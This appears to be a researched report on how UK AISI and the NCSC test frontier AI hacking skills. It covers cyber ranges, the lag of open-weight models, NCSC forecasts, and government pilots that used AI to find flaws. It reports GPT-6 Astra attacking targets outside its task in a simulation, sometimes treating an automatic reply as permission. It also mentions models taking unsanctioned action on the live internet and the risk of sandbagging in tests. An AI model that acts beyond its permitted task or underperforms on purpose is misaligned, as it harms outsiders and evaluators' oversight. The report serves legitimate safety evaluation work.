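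### What AISI changed by October

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made enough changes, with the NCSC's support, to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI's cyber ranges no longer have internet access by default. Staff have to justify it for each test, and AISI has tightened the controls on what models can reach. It also monitors runs as they happen, whereas in July its general security monitoring detected the activity only afterwards. AISI now has to design its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

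As part of this redesign, AISI promised extra checks that instructions are correct and that tasks can be solved in the intended way. These checks should make the tests safer. They should also make scores more accurate, because a model cannot show its skill on an impossible task.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its task. AISI ran the model in a simulation, where it could not reach real systems, and again switched off the cyber filters. GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which plants harmful code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

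GPT-6 Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems. It often requested permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never requested permission. A human supervisor would probably have refused, so the test may overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would complete such an attack under close supervision.

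The main limitation, according to AISI, was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. It might then have attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real, or behaved better than usual because it suspected a test. Such signs are hard to hide completely. In another AISI experiment, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, worked out AISI's name from inside an isolated environment despite measures to prevent this. A model that recognises a capability test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, making its score too low.

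OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's own tests. This differs from AISI's finding, but both could be true. A model may break fewer rules across many ordinary tasks but still be more likely, or more able, to carry out a full attack when a scenario gives it the chance. AISI counted completed attacks, so a less skilled model could score lower because it tried and failed.

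### Realism against safety

A real attacker can download tools, read about newly discovered flaws and look up an unfamiliar error message. A model without internet access can do none of this, so its score may understate what it could do in an attack. But internet access puts outsiders at risk and lets a model find a published solution to the task, in which case its score would overstate its skill.

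Mathur reported that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The models could not search for answers online or attack outside websites, but they also had only the tools on their starting machine and any they could build. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol all faced this restriction, so it did not favour one over another. Comparisons with earlier tests that allowed internet access are less reliable, because the older models had help that the newer ones did not.

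Testers could recover some of the realism by putting common tools and a fixed library of security advice inside the range. They would have to choose the material carefully, because too little would handicap the model and too much could give away the solution. Every model would also get the same library, whereas the live internet changes between tests.

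## How far freely downloadable models trail

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. In July 2026 AISI published its first measurement of how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

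### Why the gap matters to defenders

If criminals use a closed model to attack hospitals, its developer can close their accounts, filter out similar requests or withdraw the model. These measures depend on controlling access, so a developer that publishes the weights gives them up permanently. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders many casual users. But the developer can't make people who already have a copy install a safer version.

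AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. If a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw today and an open one can do so in six months, defenders with access to the closed model have six months to find and fix such flaws.

Many defenders don't have that access. ORF Middle East argues that American developers restrict their most cyber-capable models to a few hundred approved organisations, so most countries and companies may have to build their defences on open models. A water company that isn't approved gets little direct benefit from the head start, though it does benefit if its software suppliers are approved and fix their products.

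Open models can also help defenders when a closed model's safeguards block their work. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Hugging Face reported that commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own systems instead.

### Matching an open model to a closed one

AISI gives an open model the same tests as closed ones, finds the closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

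GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was the most capable open model at hacking when AISI ran its tests. On the 70-task subset of short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out four months earlier, in February 2026. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier, in November 2025.

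The range of 4 to 7 months comes mainly from one open model, GLM-5.2, and its results on two kinds of test, so it is not a margin of error. The two ends correspond to successive versions of Claude Opus, so a small change in GLM-5.2's performance could move it from one end to the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that Irregular also places GLM-5.2 between these two versions.

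The same gap in months means a larger difference in skill when progress is faster. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading model can, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

### Results on short tasks and networks

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, which put it five months behind. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated office network, it was more than seven months behind. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not among the best models at hacking even then. AISI's headline range therefore fits the best open model better than open models in general.

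GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference matters because a human attacker could take over the planning but might not be able to supply the missing skill.

AISI regards the comparison on networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. The short-task result is better supported, because the same pairs of models still matched when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. But the best models of early 2026 already solved nearly all the easier tasks, so an open model can equal them there without being equally skilled. The 27 practitioner and expert tasks in the smaller set are a better test of whether two models match, but only eight of them are expert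 tasks.

### A longer gap in CAISI's tests

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. This estimate covers cyber and four other subjects, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's.

On CAISI's cyber test of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Opus 4.6 scored 46% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 32%. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks.

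To combine the subjects, CAISI used a method based on *item response theory*, which exam designers use to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the students. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It then draws one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measures how many months apart the lines are. The estimate therefore depends less on whether a closed model happens to have the same score.

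DeepSeek's own published results suggested a gap of only about two months, compared with CAISI's eight. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. The difference between the two estimates is a good reason to be cautious about developers' own scores.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model before then. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

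| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, full exploits out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choice, which counts as a full exploit. Kimi K3 produced no full exploits. A model that could write one for 10% of such flaws would fail on all 41 only about 1% of the time, so Kimi K3 can probably exploit few such flaws, if any. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 also produced no full exploits.

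Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it finished one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. UK AISI had said the same of Claude Mythos Preview in April, though Mythos Preview finished such attacks more often. Ten runs are too few to show how reliably Kimi K3 can finish the attack, because one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

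The two institutes did not use these results to estimate the gap in months. AISI's matching method suggests a gap of about five months on this network, because Kimi K3's 17 steps are closest to the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged. The assessment has no similar match for ExploitBench, and the testers could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3 still had its safeguards, but they did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. In the earlier tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused short tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again.

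### What the open models cost

AISI compared each open model's costs with those of the closed Claude model it matched on short tasks. The task costs below are averages for tasks that both models solved on every attempt.

| Models compared | Cost per short task | Cost of a 100-million-token network run |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

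DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5. The network runs are a less fair comparison, because DeepSeek's attack cost $1.19 but did not get as far. An attacker with one valuable target would hardly care about saving $84, but one who wanted to attack thousands of small companies might.

The cost comparison also depends on which closed model the tester chooses. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar overall ability. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. Part of the large saving in AISI's figures therefore comes from the high price of Claude Opus.

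An attacker who uses an open model may not get both the advertised price and complete privacy. AISI used the prices that developers advertise for their own online services, although it ran the open models through other providers. Using DeepSeek's service gives DeepSeek a chance to monitor the user. Users can avoid this by running the model themselves, but *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that large models need hardware many users don't have. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on rented data-centre chips.

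*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends comparing models by the cost of the whole job at a fixed quality. A cheap model that reports 100 possible flaws, of which two are real, can cost more than an expensive one that reports five, because someone has to check all 100.

### How much better tools could add

AISI thinks its untuned tests slightly underestimated the open models, but other results suggest that a skilled user could get much more out of them than the tests showed. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13 points in a ranking by the consultancy Booz Allen, 67 fewer than Mythos, but it rivalled Mythos once the testers added software built for attacks, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Sonnet 5 is a closed model, and an open one might gain less from such software.

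Users can also combine open models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro on ten simulated break-ins. On its own, the model was weaker than GLM-5.1, but it approached the problems differently, so the two could achieve more together. *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* (Metz) reports that Tenzai, a security company, used Z.ai's open models to help win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks.

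These cases show that a specialist can get much more out of an open model than its score in a plain scaffold suggests. They don't necessarily mean the gap is shorter than AISI measured, because closed models also improve with better tools.

### Whether open models have matched the April jump

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models behind the large jump in April 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 had matched models from before that jump. The best evidence since then is mixed, and concerns GLM-5.3, the successor Z.ai launched in August.

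Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two on ExploitBench. Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks, so it may do better on tests like these than in other kinds of attack.

Anthropic's results also suggest a small gap. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. According to the same article, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated the gap at around four months. Four months before August was April, so on these two measures GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the jump.

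In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index and reached a different conclusion, that open models trail by six to seven months. That gap puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before the jump. Open models also seem to trail further in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI puts their average gap since January 2026 at four months.

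Irregular's tests of longer attacks fit Barry's figure better. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, a record for an open model, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. GPT-5.5, from April, solved 7 of the 11 challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. If the scenarios in these tests are about equally hard, GLM-5.3 did not match the April models at long operations, even if it was close to them at writing individual exploits.

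A November test by the evaluation company Vals AI found a smaller difference in long attacks. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives on two simulated company networks, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relayed a WIRED report. In the harder scenario, which involved moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model scored 21 out of 31 and OpenAI's scored 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. Two scenarios are too few to overturn the other results, but they suggest that the gap depends a lot on the network.

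### The NCSC's forecast for 2027

According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said in December 2026 that AISI's reporting suggested a gap of four to six months. He said open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's would likely appear during 2027. His range is slightly shorter than the one AISI published in July. AISI had not listed a newer cyber measurement of open models by late November, so he may have been using unpublished results or rounding.

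GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models trail by four to six months, a comparable one would appear between January and March 2027, or in March or April by Barry's estimate of six to seven months. Haigh's forecast covers the whole year, so it could still be right even if open models took more than twice as long as he estimated.

The date also depends on what developers publish. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests, and Axios reported at its launch that only selected security partners would get access. If developers withhold the weights of their strongest models, downloadable models will fall further behind even if the developers themselves keep pace.

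Attackers may not switch to a new open model as soon as it appears. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates the gap between the release dates of closed and open models from the time attackers take to adopt a model and from the attacks they then carry out. The time attackers spend setting up hardware and tools could give defenders some extra weeks or months. But defenders may have less time than the gap suggests, because an attacker who gets round a closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one.

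## How the NCSC uses and shapes the results

Haigh based his forecast about open models on an AISI measurement and a judgement about when attackers might have similar skills. The NCSC often uses AISI's cyber results in this way. NCSC specialists also influence the results by advising AISI on how to build the tests.

### How the two organisations work together

In *Securing the age of AI*, Powell asked the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, identified only as Kate, how confident she was in current tests of advanced models. Kate said that AISI is largely responsible for this testing. The NCSC works with AISI where their roles overlap, mainly on models with strong hacking skills and on how well safeguards hold up.

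In September 2025 the two organisations published a joint post on how people who find flaws in AI safeguards should disclose them. Software companies have long had a routine for ordinary flaws, in which a researcher reports the flaw privately and publishes the details once it is fixed. This routine is harder to apply to a method of bypassing a chatbot's refusals, because there may be no single faulty line of code to fix.

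A second joint post followed in spring 2026, soon after AISI's research on simulated attacks. According to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the post covered three uses of AI for defenders: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. It also described how organisations could prepare now so that defenders keep an advantage as models improve. AISI's attack tests were a good reason to write the post, but they did not measure how much defenders would gain from the same models.

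The NCSC influences the results most directly by helping design the tests. It helped review Zero Energy's security, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that AISI consulted it on the whole series of harder ranges built since April 2026. The NCSC sees how British organisations run their networks, so its advice should make the ranges more realistic. When Haigh said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, he was commenting on a test his own organisation had helped review, and he was relying on the NCSC's experience of those networks, which outsiders can't check.

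The two organisations also share projects. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, worked with AISI specialists to scan government code for flaws, according to its *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The NCSC and the department are also developing a national "Cyber Shield", which Futurescot described as using frontier AI to identify and respond to cyber risks.

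Another possible link is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in late 2024 with £8.2 million in funding. According to Sigmalive's *ΗΒ*, the laboratory was to work with government bodies including GCHQ, the NCSC's parent body. This alone does not establish a formal tie between the NCSC and AISI.

Less is known about what AISI and the NCSC share in private. The NCSC has access to classified intelligence about hostile states and criminal groups, and AISI has detailed records of what each model did in its tests. Each would benefit from seeing the other's material, and people who move between AISI and GCHQ would make sharing easier. However, the public record does not show whether AISI's testers see intelligence about real attackers, or whether the NCSC sees scores that AISI doesn't publish.

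### Forecasts in graded words

AISI's main evidence is a count of how often a model succeeds, while the NCSC learns about the threat mainly from *intelligence assessments*. In these, analysts combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources to judge how likely something is.

The analysts choose their probability words from a fixed scale, the yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for this work across government. The table shows the approximate probability each word stands for, with an example from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

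| Term | Approximate probability | Example from the May 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely | 55% to 75% | A technical surprise in the use of AI for cyber operations |
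| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | Criminals use AI more by 2027 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient |

On this scale, the NCSC expects events it calls "unlikely" to happen about three times in ten, though in ordinary speech the word can sound like a dismissal. If one such event happened, it would not show that the NCSC's analysts were wrong.

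We could test the forecasts better as a group than one at a time. If the NCSC called 20 events highly likely, 16 to 18 of them should happen. But many of its judgements are too general to mark as right or wrong. For example, it is hard to say exactly when intrusions have become "more effective and efficient". Nobody outside government can repeat the NCSC's assessment, because it rests partly on secret evidence, whereas another tester could repeat AISI's experiments with the same model and network.

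An assessment covers things AISI's tests leave out, such as what resources attackers have and how quickly they adopt new tools.

### The January 2024 forecast

In January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It also estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers, using a four-level scale: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

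| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
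| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected the largest gains in deception. A chatbot can write a convincing email without the spelling and translation mistakes that often give a scam away, which helps a novice more than a state that already employs good writers. The NCSC expected the smallest gains in lateral movement, because it still depended on human expertise.

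The estimate for lateral movement now looks very low, but it may have been roughly right for most of the two years it covered. In late 2025 the best models were still solving only half of AISI's apprentice tasks. In April 2026, about three months after the forecast period ended, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated office network without help, moving through about 20 machines. Even then, a model's skill in a test is different from the help that attackers actually get.

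The NCSC also said that the forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI, and that readers should keep this assumption under review. A company still using the forecast's table for planning in mid-2026 would have underestimated what models could do inside its network.

### The May 2025 forecast

In May 2025 the NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It said the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when it is exploited had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It also expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't.

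So far, events fit the first of these judgements well. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. These figures count flaws found and fixed, and Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

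The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase could be due to victims being more alert to AI, especially after Horne's public warning on 3 November, so attacks may have grown less than reports did.

The NCSC's forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 now looks like its weakest. The NCSC's reason was that skilled people would need to stay involved, but in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy's research systems in every run without human help. This result undermines that reason but does not settle the forecast, because the model started with access to internal services and faced no security team, and the NCSC was predicting what real attackers would develop. NCSC analysts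 would probably choose a higher probability if they made the forecast today.

The NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would have the investment, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. GPT-6.2 Astra is a commercial model, and its median attack on Zero Energy cost $168. OpenAI's safeguards would probably hinder an attacker who wanted to use it more than a lack of training data would. The NCSC partly foresaw this, as it thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on getting round such safeguards and sell the resulting tools as a service.

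Officials have consistently said that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster. Kate told Powell that the NCSC had not yet seen a "material shift" in how sophisticated attacks were overall. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, again said that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, and unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

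The NCSC published a successor to the May 2025 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. Its public warnings have also become more urgent. In 2025 it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable. *Cyber chief* (2026), a press notice from November, says Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Press notices are written to get attention, so the analysts' estimates may have changed less than the tone suggests.

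### How test results become advice

In April 2026, UK ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyber attacks. They described AISI as the source of an "independently verified, robust assessment" of what models can do, and the NCSC as the source of practical guidance. The Record reported that they also cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was better at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before.

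The letter recommended the same protections as for ordinary attacks. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists them:

- Boards should follow the Cyber Governance Code of Practice and take cyber security seriously at the highest level.
- Businesses should use Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme for protection against the most common attacks. It covers basics such as firewalls, software updates and control over who has access to what.
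- Businesses should follow the NCSC's advice and use Early Warning, a free service that helps organisations act before an incident gets worse.

There is a good case for this advice, though it could look too modest next to AISI's results. The models in AISI's tests mostly used the same kinds of weakness that human attackers use, such as exposed passwords and badly configured services, so a company that removes those weaknesses protects itself against both. Kate gave Powell another reason when she said that test environments always differ from real operations and that nobody can test an AI system for everything, so organisations should design their systems to contain the damage when something fails. That advice stays useful even if AISI's scores turn out to be too high or too low.

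AISI's findings can also lose detail when others summarise them. techUK told its members that AISI had found "frontier model capabilities" doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete, not its general capability. A reader could easily take techUK's summary to mean that models had become twice as dangerous in four months, which AISI had not measured.

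In June 2026 the NCSC and its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement to company leaders. They warned in the NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk* that frontier AI would fundamentally change attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They asked boards to treat cyber security as a core business risk and to check that their protections would work during a real incident. They also called for *secure by design* products, which makers build to be safe from the start instead of leaving customers to add protection later.

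In their joint statement, the agencies said AI accelerates the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of threats, while Kate said the NCSC had seen an effect on speed but not yet on sophistication. The difference may be that the agencies were describing what they expected and Kate was describing what the NCSC had observed. Horne's warning in November was closer to Kate's view. He expected more incidents because attackers could now find old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because AI had created new ways to attack.

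The NCSC also advises the people who test the models. In August 2026, after models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet during evaluations, it published a statement by Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer. He called for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected, and said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. AISI had detected its own July incident only afterwards, and has since begun to monitor its runs as they happen.

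### What Haigh claimed in December 2026

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is the clearest example of the NCSC turning a single AISI result into advice. Haigh wrote it to accompany the Zero Energy results.

Haigh called the results a significant step up and said the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", according to Help Net Security. He also said it was possible, and "perhaps" likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

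He said the test did not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", and that it provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

These statements are compatible. A model that could break into one poorly run network in 20 would fit Haigh's claim about "some share" of networks, even if it failed against every well-defended company. He did not estimate the share, and could not have done so from AISI's tests, because Zero Energy is a single network. To estimate it, the NCSC would need to know how many British organisations have each kind of weakness, and how often a model can exploit it.

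He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. This seems reasonable, because no model had finished even AISI's weakly defended office network when organisations wrote those analyses.

Haigh also listed practical steps. Most of them address something that was missing from the Zero Energy test or that made the attack easier:

| Haigh's advice | Related feature of Zero Energy |
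|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary internet access, and put systems behind identity checks or a company VPN | The models started with access to internal services, so they did not have to break in from outside |
| Fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days | The systems lacked recent security updates |
| Monitor continuously, and plan how to isolate and recover systems | Nobody investigated alerts or responded |
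| Use passkeys where possible, and protect administrator accounts | The models' goal was an administrator's password hash |
| Take offline any internet-facing system that cannot be scanned, updated or monitored | The network had no forgotten old systems |

The steps are consistent with the remaining barriers to a real attack that AISI identified. Mathur quoted AISI as saying that an attacker would still have to get into the network and then "avoid or outpace" anyone watching it. But AISI has not tested how well Haigh's measures would stop a model. They are based on long experience with human attackers, and testing them against GPT-6.2 Astra would require a range with an active security team.

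Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new. What had changed, he said, was how urgently organisations needed to follow it.

### A month of scanning government code

AISI and the NCSC have also helped test whether frontier models can find flaws in real systems, so that defenders can fix them first. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre published the results of its pilot in June 2026.

Over a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly to scan public code with frontier models. The government publishes much of its source code by default, so the teams could give it to outside AI companies with little extra checking. The centre gave the teams access to models and let each build its own tools.

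One team built a chain of six AI agents that sorted possible flaws, validated them, audited the code, traced how it behaved, judged the result and wrote a summary. Each agent challenged the work of the one before. In one case, the agents lowered a flaw's severity after finding a backup mechanism that limited the damage. A person then checked every line, confirmed whether the system was exposed and removed false alarms.

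Another team began with conventional scanners, which look for known patterns such as a password left in the code. An AI model then read the source code, using the scanners' findings as leads. Other agents looked for ways to combine small flaws into a complete attack, and a final stage checked whether each finding was viable. A third department wrote instructions based on an audit of hundreds of its services, so that different people could repeat the same kind of check.

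The teams reported 407 findings. The worst would have let an attacker skip a login, see private data or run code on a government machine. Departments already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections in place, but some flaws were new to them. They fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

One critical flaw affected the code for an important government digital service. The service used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to run automatic jobs when someone proposed a change. A stranger could put a command in a comment under a proposed change, and a job would copy it into its settings and run it. GitHub's usual protection against unknown contributors did not help because the comment, not the proposed change, started the job. An attacker could have used this to steal access tokens and then approve their own changes to the service's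 code.

The models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This leaves out staff time, which could easily have cost more. If someone spent just one hour checking each finding at £50 an hour, the checking would have cost about £20,000. The centre reported that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them, but it did not publish the number of false alarms or the hours staff spent on them, so we can't calculate the full cost of finding a real flaw.

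The centre concluded that the set-up around a model matters more than the choice of model. It said AISI's research supported this, with many models at or near the frontier performing about equally well at scanning code. Scanning code is only one part of an attack, however, and the choice of model made an enormous difference in AISI's cyber ranges. A good set-up can break scanning into small, separate jobs, while a model in Zero Energy had to plan the whole operation itself.

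The pilot did not compare the AI teams with similar teams using only conventional tools on the same code. The centre says the models could trace flaws from one service to another, which ordinary scanners can't do, but it is unclear how many of the 407 flaws a skilled person would have found without them. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC has said that government teams are finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. This supports the idea of a large gain, but it is an official's estimate rather than a measured comparison.

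### AISI's attack on its own cloud

In July 2026 AISI published *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a similar test of its own research platform. The two-week exercise took place in a staging environment, a separate copy of the platform with the same defences but no real data or ordinary users.

AISI assumed that the attacker already had the access of an ordinary researcher. The goal was to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login details. AISI tried three methods:

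| Method | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | A coding agent reviewed AISI's private code for security flaws | Most reports of serious flaws, but also the most false or exaggerated ones |
| Autonomous attack | An agent started with a researcher's access and tried to reach forbidden data | Found a serious and unexpected route to other users' data |
| Attack with a human | A security researcher approved each of the model's actions and followed up the best leads | Found the same underlying misconfiguration |

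Having the model read the code took the least human effort to start but the most in total. An experienced engineer found that many of the flaws the model rated as serious were less important or impossible to exploit. AISI had accepted some of them as trade-offs and had dealt with others elsewhere in the code, where the model had failed to check. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort the real problems from the rest.

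The other two methods took more work to set up but gave more reliable results, because the agent could try an attack and see whether it worked. The most serious attack needed five steps and let an ordinary user take over other people's workloads and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could understand the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

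One model found this attack for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. As in the government pilot, these figures exclude staff time. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

The test also provides some evidence about detection, which the cyber ranges mostly lack. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials and unexpected network traffic. A company's choice of monitoring system therefore matters a lot, but even the better system would help only if someone acted on its alerts in time.

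AISI advises other defenders to read the NCSC's "10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities" before they try this, so that they can cope with the results. Whitehouse warned about the same problem in October 2025, when he told a security event that AI would reveal more weaknesses than organisations could sort and fix, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. He still expected Britain to end up better protected, after a "painful correction" for companies that could not use AI to defend themselves. In both trials, checking the results took more effort than finding them, which supports his warning about capacity.

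### What finding your own flaws shows about attack

The government pilot is the better guide to what an outsider could do, because the code was public. Anyone with access to similar models could have searched it in the same way, found some of the same flaws and not reported them, though they might have had to get round a model's safeguards first.

AISI's cloud test is less useful for judging the threat from outsiders, because the models started with a researcher's access and one method also used private source code. An outsider would have to steal a researcher's account before trying the same thing. The test is a better guide to what happens after such a theft, or if an employee turns against the organisation.

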